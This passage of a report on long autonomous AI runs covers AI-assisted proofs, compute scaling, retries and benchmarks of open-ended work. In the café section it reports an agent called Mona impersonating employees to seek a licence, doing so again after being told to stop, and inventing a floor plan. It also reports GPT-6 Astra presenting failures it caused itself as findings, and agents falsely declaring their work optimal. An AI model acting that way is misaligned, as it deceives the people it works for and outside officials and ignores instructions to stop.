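These checks confirm that the hypothesis is true but do not show why. Rubinstein used several AI models to help him write a guide for human readers. The second draft was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it did not prove outright. Mathematicians had a verified proof of their most famous problem before any of them could explain it fully in ordinary mathematical language.

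The proof came far earlier than experts had expected. Williams notes that Terence Tao of UCLA had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof, and that skilled forecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. A person might have proved it first. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared a draft proof with other mathematicians, which ran to more than 900 pages and was written without AI. He says the draft is far from ready and has a number of problems.

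In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign for decades before anyone knew which problems AI would solve. This makes it a much fairer test than a problem picked from a list of successes, and helps answer the suspicion that AI succeeds only on famous problems that happen to be easy for it.

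### Software: a C compiler and a shorter proof

Software can also have a reliable checker, though usually a weaker one than mathematics has. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for the C programming language. A compiler turns code that people write into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked without internet access for about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, producing 140 million output tokens and costing just under $20,000. The 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux operating system and passed about 99% of the tests in a demanding suite.

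Carlini supplied the tests and the scaffold, which started a new session whenever an agent finished one, but mostly left the agents alone. The agents divided up the work by claiming tasks in shared files. This worked while there were hundreds of small failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. It stopped working when they tried to compile Linux, which was in effect one huge test. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the Linux files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with Claude's compiler. Each agent then had different files and bugs to work on.

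The finished compiler had serious defects. It needed GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with its optimisations turned off. Towards the end, new features and fixes often broke existing features. People have written much better C compilers, so the achievement was how quickly and cheaply this one was written. The agents also had a working compiler to compare theirs with, which the developers of a truly new product would not have.

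The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a huge piece of software, and most of its code was unnecessary, though none of it was wrong. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves exactly the same five theorems and that six different kernels accept it. Shortening most software so drastically would risk introducing bugs that the tests might miss, but here a complete checker made the change safe.

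### Many agents or one long run

The table gives the size of four of these runs. The figures in the last column are calculated as if every agent worked the whole time, so the true figures may be lower.

| Run | Agents | Clock time | Agent-hours at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann attempt, August | A coordinator and 60 sub-agents | 54 hours | 3,300 |
| Euler equations | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | 5,000 |
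| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 880,000 |
| C compiler | 16 | About two weeks | 5,400 |

The Navier–Stokes figure equals 440 years of full-time work, but no agent worked for more than 88 hours. If the 10,000 or so agents shared the 130 billion tokens equally, each wrote about 13 million. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that is a little over a working year of thought per agent and almost 11,000 working years for the whole run. The longest chain of thoughts that each built on the one before was probably closer to one working year than to 11,000, because messages between agents don't add hours. The case for longer autonomous work began with a scientist who could never think for more than five minutes, whereas the Navier–Stokes run is closer to 10,000 scientists who each had less than four days.

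A very large team can succeed even if nearly all of its members fail. If 10,000 agents work independently and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%. But the team also has to recognise the correct proof. This is easy with Lean, because its kernel rejects mistaken proofs. If the agents wrote business plans instead and only one plan was good, someone would have to find it among 9,999 others that might look just as convincing.

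OpenAI's agents, however, worked together, sending an average of about 270 messages each, and the group that succeeded had insights from other groups. Some of the work also had to happen in order. If the Euler team started at the same time as the others, its result arrived after about 50 hours, leaving the Navier–Stokes agents about 38 hours to use it. The run was a wide search with at least two stages, and people at OpenAI decided when to move from one to the next. It therefore does not fit METR's description of short work that a thousand people could do separately.

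The August attempt at the Riemann hypothesis is much closer to what supporters of longer runs have in mind. One coordinator kept the project going for more than two days, later agents read the reports of earlier ones, and the person in charge contributed little mathematics. It also produced the weakest result of the mathematical runs, and the strongest came from a project in which a specialist chose the route. This does not prove that the specialist made the difference, because the models were also improving quickly, and the same unaided approach might have gone much further by November.

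### New ideas or greater persistence

Tao told Patel in March that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The quasi-Riemann proof makes a new connection. Williams writes that the full proof is still too long and too rough for anyone to say whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Alpöge's example of the theta lifts suggests that it does, but he is one of the proof's discoverers and works for the company that makes Claude.

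The mathematician Kit Yates is more impressed. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, referring to a move the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. He thinks people will remember the proof as the point at which AI overtook humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. Anthropic was more modest about the August result, presenting it as a case of AI extending the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

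A major result in computer science can be only a small step from an old idea. In 2026, for example, an internal Anthropic model found faster algorithms for several basic problems, including finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. Many researchers had believed that no such improvement was possible. One of the two computer scientists who wrote up the proof recognised its central approach. A student had tried it on a few mathematical objects without success and put the notes aside in March 2023, although the object that worked was already in a paper from 1982.

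The computer scientist then gave those notes and the 1982 paper to two public models and asked them to refute a conjecture on which the result depended. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in about 20 minutes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 27. Without the notes, both models failed in all three of their attempts, and one run of Fable 5.1 ended with doubts that this route could lead to a refutation at all. The experiment was small, with only one successful run per model, but the notes made a striking difference. The public models could not supply the approach themselves. People had already thought of it but had lacked the patience to keep trying it on one object after another.

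The approach was already in the unpublished notes, but the internal model had presumably never seen them, so it must have found the approach in some other way. The computer scientist thinks it could do this only because of the field's earlier work and intuitions, and the same is true to some extent of any human mathematician.

AI systems can be superhuman in their persistence alone. Few mathematicians would try 650 failed ideas in 54 hours, and no group of people could exchange 2.7 million messages about one proof in less than four days. If many open problems need only a combination of known ideas that nobody has had time to try, systems like these could solve many of them without inventing new concepts. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, in late November Anthropic and, a few hours later, OpenAI released Lean-verified proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie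 Valiant made in 1979.

That conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a table. For a two-by-two table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly even for very large tables, but the proofs show that no comparably quick way exists to calculate the permanent by adding and multiplying the entries. Both companies proved this using the same kind of system and checker, so the result was probably not a lucky accident in one run.

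In all these cases, people had chosen the question, often long before computers existed. The runs therefore don't show whether AI can also decide what is worth asking and invent the concepts needed to ask it, which Ord says mathematicians still have to do. Lean only verifies answers, so it can't be used to judge whether a question was a good one.

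## What extra time and computing buy on one problem

OpenAI spent millions of dollars on its Navier–Stokes run, but spending ten times as much would not have made the proof ten times better. Most work is less all-or-nothing. A program's speed, for example, can improve in small steps, so researchers can measure what each extra hour adds. They can also compare ways of using the same amount of computing: one agent working longer, several agents each starting from scratch with only the best result kept, or a group dividing the work.

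### Letting one agent work for longer

Longer tasks need more tokens, even when the agent is highly capable. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each of 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the time a person would need. When a task took people twice as long, agents typically needed 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. One simulated attack on a company's network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. An agent with too small a token limit may therefore fail at a task it could have finished with a larger one.

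Token limits have a large effect on time horizons. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. That is a sevenfold gain for 20 times the tokens, which implies about a 4.5-fold gain for a tenfold increase. At AISI's earlier estimate that horizons double every 4.7 months, the same sevenfold gain from better models would have taken 13 months.

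The gain depends heavily on the work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models released between May 2025 and March 2026 more tokens than evaluators usually allow:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Increase in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
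| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |

The budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large and less than doubled, so we can't infer much from their small gains about the effect of a tenfold increase. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. HealthBench is the clearest case of wasted tokens, because using more than 600 times as many added almost nothing.

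*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research group, followed five models through 134 tasks for at least 12 hours each. The average score after time *t* closely fitted an S-shaped curve:

*S*(*t*) = *S*max / (1 + (*t*mid / *t*)^β)

Here *S*max is the score the model would eventually approach, *t*mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the climb is. A model with a ceiling of 60 points, a halfway time of two hours and β = 1 scores 20 after one hour, 50 after ten and 58.8 after a hundred. The first tenfold increase in time adds 30 points and the next adds fewer than nine.

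The curve also fitted the average of 18 tasks that ran for 72 hours, though those runs covered only two models. *EdgeBench* found that the learning speed of new models about doubles every three months. At that rate, a model released ten months later would need a tenth of the time to get equally far up its own curve.

Single runs improve much less smoothly than the average. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 12 or 24 hours on each of 25 tasks to make AI software more efficient. In 135 of the 150 runs, the agent improved its best result during the second half. The median gain was 3%, but 33 runs gained more than 10%.

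It is hard to know when to stop such a run. In 51 runs, the agent found a new best result after spending at least a quarter of its time without improvement. The agents were also unreliable judges of when to stop. One model, GLM 5.3 Flash, declared a task complete, then raised its score by 25% after the scaffold prompted it to keep working.

In its 24 hours on one task, Opus 5.5 designed a way to compress the data a video model keeps in memory while generating a video. The method shrank the data about 20-fold and produced better-looking videos than the best human design in the comparison, which shrank the data about sevenfold. So a day of steady refinement can beat specialists' published work, at least when a program can score every attempt.

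### People over the same days

In 2024, METR tested agents and human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems, under several time limits. The agents were ahead after two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time. Agents have improved greatly since then, so this result is mainly of historical interest. However, a 2026 study found a similar pattern over a longer period.

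*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) uses Elo ratings, which come from chess, to compare results on problems with different scoring systems. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning. If one side makes ten independent attempts at a problem and the other makes one, all by the same method, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten attempts has ten-to-one odds of winning. Repeated independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing, whatever the problem.

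This gives a standard for judging a long run. An agent that gains more than 400 points from ten times as many tokens is benefiting from its earlier work. Otherwise, it would do better to start again from scratch. Liu and colleagues ran four agents, using models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 14 problems for up to 100 million tokens. Several beat the 400-point rate at first. By the end, all four had fallen below it on average, although their results were still improving.

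In a programming contest with no known best answer, the agents' progress flattened out while the strongest human contestants kept improving for days, and the top ten overtook both agents in the comparison. Liu and colleagues read this as evidence that people learn about a problem as they work on it, which supports Patel's complaint about learning on the job. Comparing the agents with the top ten favors people, because contestants who stopped improving early would have been unlikely to finish there. The agents also used models older than GPT-6 Astra.

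### Making many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each independent attempt has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% after five attempts, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. With more attempts, this chance approaches 100%, unless the chance per attempt is zero, in which case it stays at zero.

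An average success rate doesn't show whether every task has the same chance of success or some tasks always fail. Near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third of METR's tasks, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, three attempts would solve 87.5% of them. With METR's split, and a 50% chance on the mixed third, three attempts would solve 62.5%, and further attempts could never raise the total above two thirds. Wiblin concludes that retries alone can't remove the need for people in such work.

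METR runs each task only six times, so a task that an agent "never" solved may still be solvable with more attempts. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would fail all six about 74% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in a hundred attempts. The limit of two thirds is therefore a good guide to what a handful of retries can achieve, but may be too low for thousands.

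Making many attempts also requires a way to recognise the successful one. With a perfect checker, such as Lean's kernel, this takes almost no effort. Without one, choosing at random among the attempts gives the same success rate as making a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly without telling them whether the answers were right. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so counting only the last submission lowered their scores.

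### One long run or several short ones

Several experiments have compared one long run with multiple short attempts that use the same total amount of computing. McFadyen and colleagues found that ten short attempts beat one long run by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam when one correct answer among the ten counted as success. On FrontierMath the advantage was less than 3 points, and the three newest models tested on that benchmark did better with the single long run.

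Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on six tasks. For small pieces of code, the best of four short runs scored about 3% higher than one run four times as long. For complete systems, the best short run reached only 77% of the long run's score. In a complete system, a change to one part can slow down another, so an agent has more to discover before its improvements work together.

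*SEAR* (2026), a robotics experiment, compared a single two-hour session with the best of three 40-minute attempts. The single session scored 5 to 24 points higher when the model needed more than 40 minutes to get its first success. Models that succeeded sooner did slightly better with three attempts. These results suggest that an attempt should be long enough to reach a first success, and that starting over becomes more worthwhile after that.

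The best session length can lie between one long run and many short ones. On a shape-packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions. The best result rated 264 Elo points above one long session and 355 above the best of ten short ones, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. *EdgeBench*, however, found that continuous runs beat restarts. Both findings can hold if the *EdgeBench* agents had not run long enough for their own history to stop helping them.

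### Dividing the work

Giving agents different jobs avoids some of the waste in repeated attempts, but they can still hinder one another. *Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that shared their findings while optimising code for a graphics chip. The last improvement came after 231 million tokens, but the agents went on to use a billion, repeatedly declaring their solution optimal. In 98% of the final 1,500 sessions, they ran no tools. Restarting them did not help, because each one resumed the conversation in which it had decided to stop.

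Zhang and colleagues built a system that discards these conversations. The scaffold keeps the candidate solutions and test results, and an "advisor" agent reads a summary and assigns a different experiment to each worker. Every worker starts with an empty context window and sees only its assignment, its current code and the latest feedback. On one code-optimisation task, the system needed 93% fewer tokens to match the final result of the best existing system. The advisor used less than 0.6% of the tokens. Most of the other comparisons used one run per system, because a run could cost thousands of dollars.

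More workers also save time, but the speedup is smaller than the increase in workers. Fifteen workers used the same token budget about seven times as fast as one. If Amdahl's law describes this system, about 8% of the work had to happen in sequence, and an unlimited number of workers would be only about 12 times as fast as one.

### The dispute over cost

Extra computing is useful only if someone will pay for it. Toby Ord argued in 2025 that much of the recent progress came from spending more on each task, so METR's horizons might include work that AI could do but not economically. Wiblin, drawing on Ord's analysis, said in January 2026 that more than two thirds of reasoning models' improvement had come from longer thinking. He added that some agents already cost about as much per hour as a software engineer, which left little room to increase their thinking time another tenfold.

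Anders Cairns Woodruff of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, drew a different conclusion from METR's data. He compared the cost of an agent's successful runs with what a person would charge for the same tasks. For tasks near each model's 50% horizon, the AI cost about 3% as much as the person, and that percentage had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Agents were using far more tokens mainly because they were doing bigger tasks, for which people would also charge more.

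Ord and Woodruff disagree largely because they measured different things. Ord looked for the spending limit per task at which a model's horizon nearly stopped growing, then divided that limit by the horizon. For GPT-5, this gave about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. But a model's horizon also depends on its successes at much longer tasks, so the limit has to be high enough to pay for those. Woodruff found that GPT-5's successful runs on one-to-two-hour tasks cost a median of $1.29.

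Woodruff's figure better indicates what a company would pay for a typical success, but it may be too low for work in general, because agents might succeed mostly on cheap tasks. When he included failed runs to check this, some reasoning models cost more, but there was no upward trend in cost. Horizons also still doubled about every three months when he counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 as much as paying a person.

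In July, Wiblin withdrew much of his earlier pessimism, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark. He no longer expects the cost of inference to limit AI much in the next few years.

### Spending thirty times as much

If AI costs 3% as much as a person, a company could use about 33 times as much computing on a task before the AI cost as much as the person. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, an increase of about that size would make horizons roughly nine times as long, equivalent to 11 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The company could do this only once, and after that, longer horizons would have to come from better models or cheaper tokens.

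Longer runs would probably raise METR's time horizons less, because METR already tries to give agents enough tokens for their performance to level off. The company could buy more attempts instead. The table assumes METR's thirds, a 50% chance of success on the middle group, a free and perfect checker, and attempts that each cost 3% of what a person would charge. The agent stops when it succeeds, and a person does whatever it can't finish.

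| Attempts allowed | Tasks the AI completes | AI cost, as share of a person's | Total cost, including the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 53% |
| 2 | 58% | 4.5% | 46% |
| 5 | 66% | 8% | 42% |
| 10 | 67% | 13% | 46% |
| 33 | 67% | 36% | 69% |

The first few retries save money, but after about five, the agent uses nearly all its extra computing on tasks it never solves. Using the whole thirtyfold allowance would cost more than letting the agent try once and then calling in a person.

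Checking can remove even the early savings. If a person has to spend a fifth of the task's length reviewing each attempt, one attempt followed by human work on the failures costs 73% of what it would cost to have a person do all the work. Allowing a second attempt raises this to 76%. The reviewer's time then matters far more than the price of tokens.

These comparisons with wages don't apply to a problem that nobody can yet solve. A company that wants a new proof or a better drug can't hire someone to produce it for a known price, so it might reasonably spend far more than 33 times the usual amount.

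### Where longer runs level off

Longer runs help most when an agent is making progress but runs out of time or computing. In *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on the web, Claude Opus 4.6 fully completed 44.5% of tasks with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. Even if every run that reached the 200-step limit had eventually succeeded, the total would have been 86%. The remaining failures had other causes, such as the agent leaving the website partway through to write a program that didn't work.

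Extra tokens may also improve work without finishing it, and some unfinished work, such as a half-finished tax return, may be worth very little to the person who has to submit it. In the computer-use test *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the gains from extra tokens were mostly in partial credit. On tasks that take people more than 163 minutes, none of the models compared completed everything.

More time helps least when an agent doesn't detect its own mistakes. *SWE-Shift* (2026) tests programming agents while a collaborator changes the files or tools they are using. Some agents passed the original tests but deleted the collaborator's valid work or relied on outdated information. Raising the token budget from 4 million to 16 million increased scores by less than 0.3 points, and the best system stayed at about 12%.

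Choosing between long-term directions can also be difficult because the deciding evidence may appear only later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asked models to choose between ways of continuing a project. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for the related GPT-5.6 Luna. Both models reasoned longest about the choices they got wrong most often, probably because those choices depended on evidence found only in the later work. An agent could get that evidence by following each direction for a while, which is easy if a trial takes an hour of computing but much harder if it takes a year of a company's time.

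## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to open-ended work

Long autonomous runs have had their greatest successes on tasks whose results a program can check. In other work, people often have to follow a direction for a year before they know whether it was right, and a manager may never learn whether a new product was a good idea. Whether long runs lead to AGI depends heavily on whether the same skill carries over to work that a program can't check, since Ngo's scale covers most cognitive tasks and Hassabis's definition covers all of them.

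### Why most work gives little feedback

Reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of graded attempts. Suppose a model has to make 10,000 of them to become good at some kind of work. The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on the time it takes to judge each attempt:

| Work | Time to judge one attempt | Attempts at once | Time for 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
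| A program with automatic tests | 1 minute | 1,000 | 10 minutes |
| A report that an expert reads | 30 minutes | 10 | 3 working months |
| Running a café | 2 months | 10 | 167 years |

An AI company could hire more experts or open more cafés, but each would cost far more than another copy of a programming exercise.

The feedback also has to be informative. Many new cafés go out of business no matter who runs them, so a failure is weak evidence that the manager did anything wrong. The manager will have made thousands of decisions about staff, menus and prices, and the final bank balance does not show which mattered. In a programming exercise, by contrast, the model can run the tests after every change and see which ones still fail.

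Wiblin calls the amount of such information "feedback density", and says that METR and many others consider it the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. His example of a job with very little feedback is that of a chief executive, who has to decide what to pay attention to. The effects of a chief executive's decision may take years to appear, and even then it may be impossible to tell whether the decision was right.

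AI is so good at programming partly because programming provides plentiful feedback. AI companies have also worked harder on it than on any other skill, partly because programmers' high pay makes coding agents valuable. These two explanations lead to different forecasts for other kinds of work. If the companies have merely neglected that work, they could start training models for it at any time, but extra effort will help much less if the work has no good test.

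One way to create a test is to have a second model grade each attempt against requirements experts have written. This is quick and works for almost any written task. But training strengthens whatever the grader rewards, so if the grader tends to give higher scores to long reports with confident conclusions, the model will learn to write them, whether or not the conclusions are right.

### Short professional tasks

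GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers a much wider range of work than METR's suite. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, from real estate brokers to personal financial advisers, designed computer-based tasks like those in their jobs. Graders compare a model's answer with a professional's. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best models beat the professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the professional's answer over Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time.

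People graded the answers in 2025, but AI models graded the later ones, and people might have rated them lower. Wiblin does not think this explains the whole rise, because less than a year earlier AI graders still preferred the human answers. But newer models may have improved partly by learning to write in a way that AI graders like.

This result counts against the view that current models are good only at software. But GDPval's instructions state what the client wants, and working that out is part of the job. A real financial adviser may spend most of a meeting finding out what the client is worried about. Models can now do parts of many jobs, provided that someone else divides the work into tasks.

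In 2025, METR also applied its time-horizon method to existing benchmarks outside software. It found that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and mathematics, but were growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so at one doubling every seven months, computer use would lag by three to four years.

Similar growth on benchmarks outside software makes the software trend more relevant to other fields, but only those with a clear measure of success. METR needs success rates to calculate a time horizon, so it used benchmarks that mostly had answers a program could check. Growth on these benchmarks is weak evidence about work that no program can score.

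METR's original software tasks have the same limitation. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes five systematic differences between those tasks and real work, all of which METR has acknowledged. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents, rarely limit the resources an agent can use, seldom penalize a single mistake, and take place in settings that change only when the agent changes them. Running a café differs from these tasks in all five ways.

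### METR's tests of judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks to METR's suite that depend on judgment. In one, a model had to design a new AI evaluation for METR's research, and METR's staff scored the design. In another, the model had to score philosophical arguments. These tasks require deciding what is worth measuring and recognising a bad argument, which are abilities a researcher needs when there is no answer key.

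METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring the arguments. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both findings can be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being good enough for a research team to spend time on.

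Going from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year is progress, but we can't calculate a growth rate from it, because nobody knows how much further a design has to improve before METR would use it. METR also had only a few judgment tasks. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that this kind of work is much harder to study, "and especially to quantify", as Faisal reports.

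Tests like these will become harder to interpret as models improve. When people's opinions are the standard, a model with better judgment than those people loses points for disagreeing with them. In *TASTE*, the experiment on choosing between research proposals, a typical researcher scores 77%, but a model with far better judgment than any of the researchers might get the same score. The tested models still score close enough to chance that this doesn't matter much.

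### Epoch's own work

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks that its own employees do, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Like employees, the models had to gather information and use tools. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* how well the models met the standards Epoch applies to its staff.

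Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would need 100% before handing a task over. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected the models' work or asked for changes on every task if a person had submitted it.

Models may meet the easiest requirements first, so a score of 65% does not mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the work. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was evaluating too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, which a reader who did not check the settings could easily have believed.

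Fable 5.1 made a more obvious mistake on a design task, producing a crowded graphic despite having many examples of Epoch's style. One of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple chart. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or learning a pattern from examples. This comparison is useful because the same models did both kinds of work for the same employer, though 11 tasks are too few to measure the difference precisely.

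In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, and found that they also fell short (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that part of their work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test focused on what people still have to do. But if Epoch keeps removing them, the average score could stay well below 100% even as AI takes over more of the work.

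### What OpenAI says about its agents

OpenAI also leaves the most open-ended decisions to people. In September, it said that its staff still set research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Two months later, when it published figures on its agents' work, the company described people as "still central to AI development", according to Udinmwen.

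Those figures show that success depends on more than feedback. The agents failed at most complex coding tasks involving inference, even though a company can measure whether inference code runs quickly and gives the right output. They probably failed more because the work was difficult than because it lacked a test. Difficulty may also explain some of the gap between benchmarks and real jobs, in which case ordinary progress in coding would narrow that gap.

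### Month-long projects

AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from mid-2026, gives models about a month of work in fields such as product management and industry strategy. The model has to sort through thousands of disorganised files and balance people's competing demands. In July, Fable had the best results, but it fully completed only about 3% of tasks.

An all-or-nothing score can make a model look worse than it is. Suppose each project has 20 requirements, and the model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. If that chance is 84%, the model will meet all 20 on only 3% of projects. At 95% it will complete 36% of them, and at 99% it will complete 82%.

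The share of perfect projects could therefore stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. A client might be satisfied with 19 requirements out of 20, unless the missing one was the main reason for the project. For example, a strategy report with excellent charts and the wrong recommendation would do more harm than no report.

### Running a business

Vending-Bench 2 goes further by putting a model in charge of a whole simulated business. The model starts with $500 and a vending machine, and tries to make as much money as it can. Wiblin reports that models finished with about $1,000 in mid-2025 and about $10,000 a year later. The benchmark's creators think a good human player could make more than $60,000.

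The best strategy, an odd one, involves persuading suppliers to sell stock for almost nothing, then filling the machine with high-margin items such as family-sized bags of Doritos. Wiblin thinks the models miss this because, unlike a sensible person, they do not stop to analyse how to make the most profit.

The scores also mix business skill with ethics. Some recent models made less money because their developers had trained them to avoid ruthless tactics. A model that refuses to bully a supplier may earn less than its predecessor and still be a better manager for most real companies.

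The AI Village gives groups of models practical goals to pursue in the real world rather than in a simulation. Over one to two years, its models raised $2,000 for charity, organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended, sold $200 worth of merchandise, recruited 39 participants for an experiment and attracted 98 newsletter subscribers. A capable person could have done all this in far less time.

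The models did improve, however. Earlier ones forgot what they were doing and became confused about their circumstances, so they needed people to step in before they could accomplish anything. By July 2026 the models could keep going but still got little done, partly because they spent too much time planning and too little carrying out their plans.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas and managed them through Slack. It arranged electricity and broadband and applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit. It ordered coffee and food on most days, but sometimes it missed the ordering deadline and left the café without any.

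Other mistakes were more serious. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them, and it invented a floor plan for the seating application. It also impersonated an Andon Labs employee to try to get an alcohol licence, and when someone told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

By early July, about two months after it opened, the café had sold $10,378 of coffee and pastries, but its bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. If all the sales and no other money went into that account, the café had spent about $26,400, or roughly $2.50 for every dollar it took in. At that rate, the $2,000 would have lasted about another week, though some of the spending may have been one-off opening costs.

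These figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost of training on real businesses. If 10,000 cafés each lost $16,000 in two months, the total would be $160 million. A large AI company could afford that, but the training would cover only one kind of business, and the results would depend partly on luck, location and the baristas.

Luna, an agent that uses Claude, runs Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco. It handled daily operations fairly well, although it had some trouble with scheduling and ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom. Its main weakness was that it gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. In about three months the shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000, mostly because of rent.

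Neither business was compared with a similar one run by a person, and many new cafés run by people also lose money, so the balances are weaker evidence of bad management than they look. The individual decisions are better evidence, because no competent manager would invent a floor plan. Still, an agent that can open a café, hire people and serve customers is already doing a great deal of open-ended work, most of which has no automatic test.

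### Spillover from checkable tasks

Skill on checkable tasks seems to carry over in part. Planning, tracking progress and noticing mistakes are useful in almost any long project, so a model might learn them from programming and then use them to run a café. Brown gives Deep Research as an example of such a transfer.

But models may have improved at open-ended work because companies trained them on it directly. The improvement on GDPval could come from skills learned in programming, or from the questions and example answers that AI companies have paid professionals to write. Companies publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

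Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty of *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that the best models of six months earlier had struggled to beat. The player has to make many choices whose value becomes clear only later. If companies did not train the models on this game, the improvement suggests that planning skills learned elsewhere carried over. But the game has fixed rules and a clear result, so it is much closer to a programming exercise than to running a business.

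If models do much better on tasks that suit their training, their skill has not spread far. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested for this using features of METR's tasks, listed in advance, that might favour AI. The three most promising features had small effects, one of them in the direction opposite to the one predicted. The only feature that stood out in a wider list was whether someone could do the task using known approaches alone. That result was barely significant on one measure, and with so many features tested, it could easily be chance.

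This appears to support spillover, but METR's tasks may be too similar to one another to reveal differences in ability. The author still believes that AI is unusually strong at some kinds of work, and suspects that this would be much clearer outside METR's suite. Comparing automatically scored tasks with each other cannot show how models would do on work that can't be scored automatically.

METR's 2025 review of agents' code compared the parts of a job that tests covered with the parts they did not. The reviewers sorted faults into five groups: errors in core functions, poor test coverage, bad documentation, formatting violations and other quality problems. Every attempt had faults from at least three groups. The agents' ability to pass tests did not fully carry over even to other parts of the same job, though current models are much stronger than the ones METR reviewed.

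### Lasting or closing?

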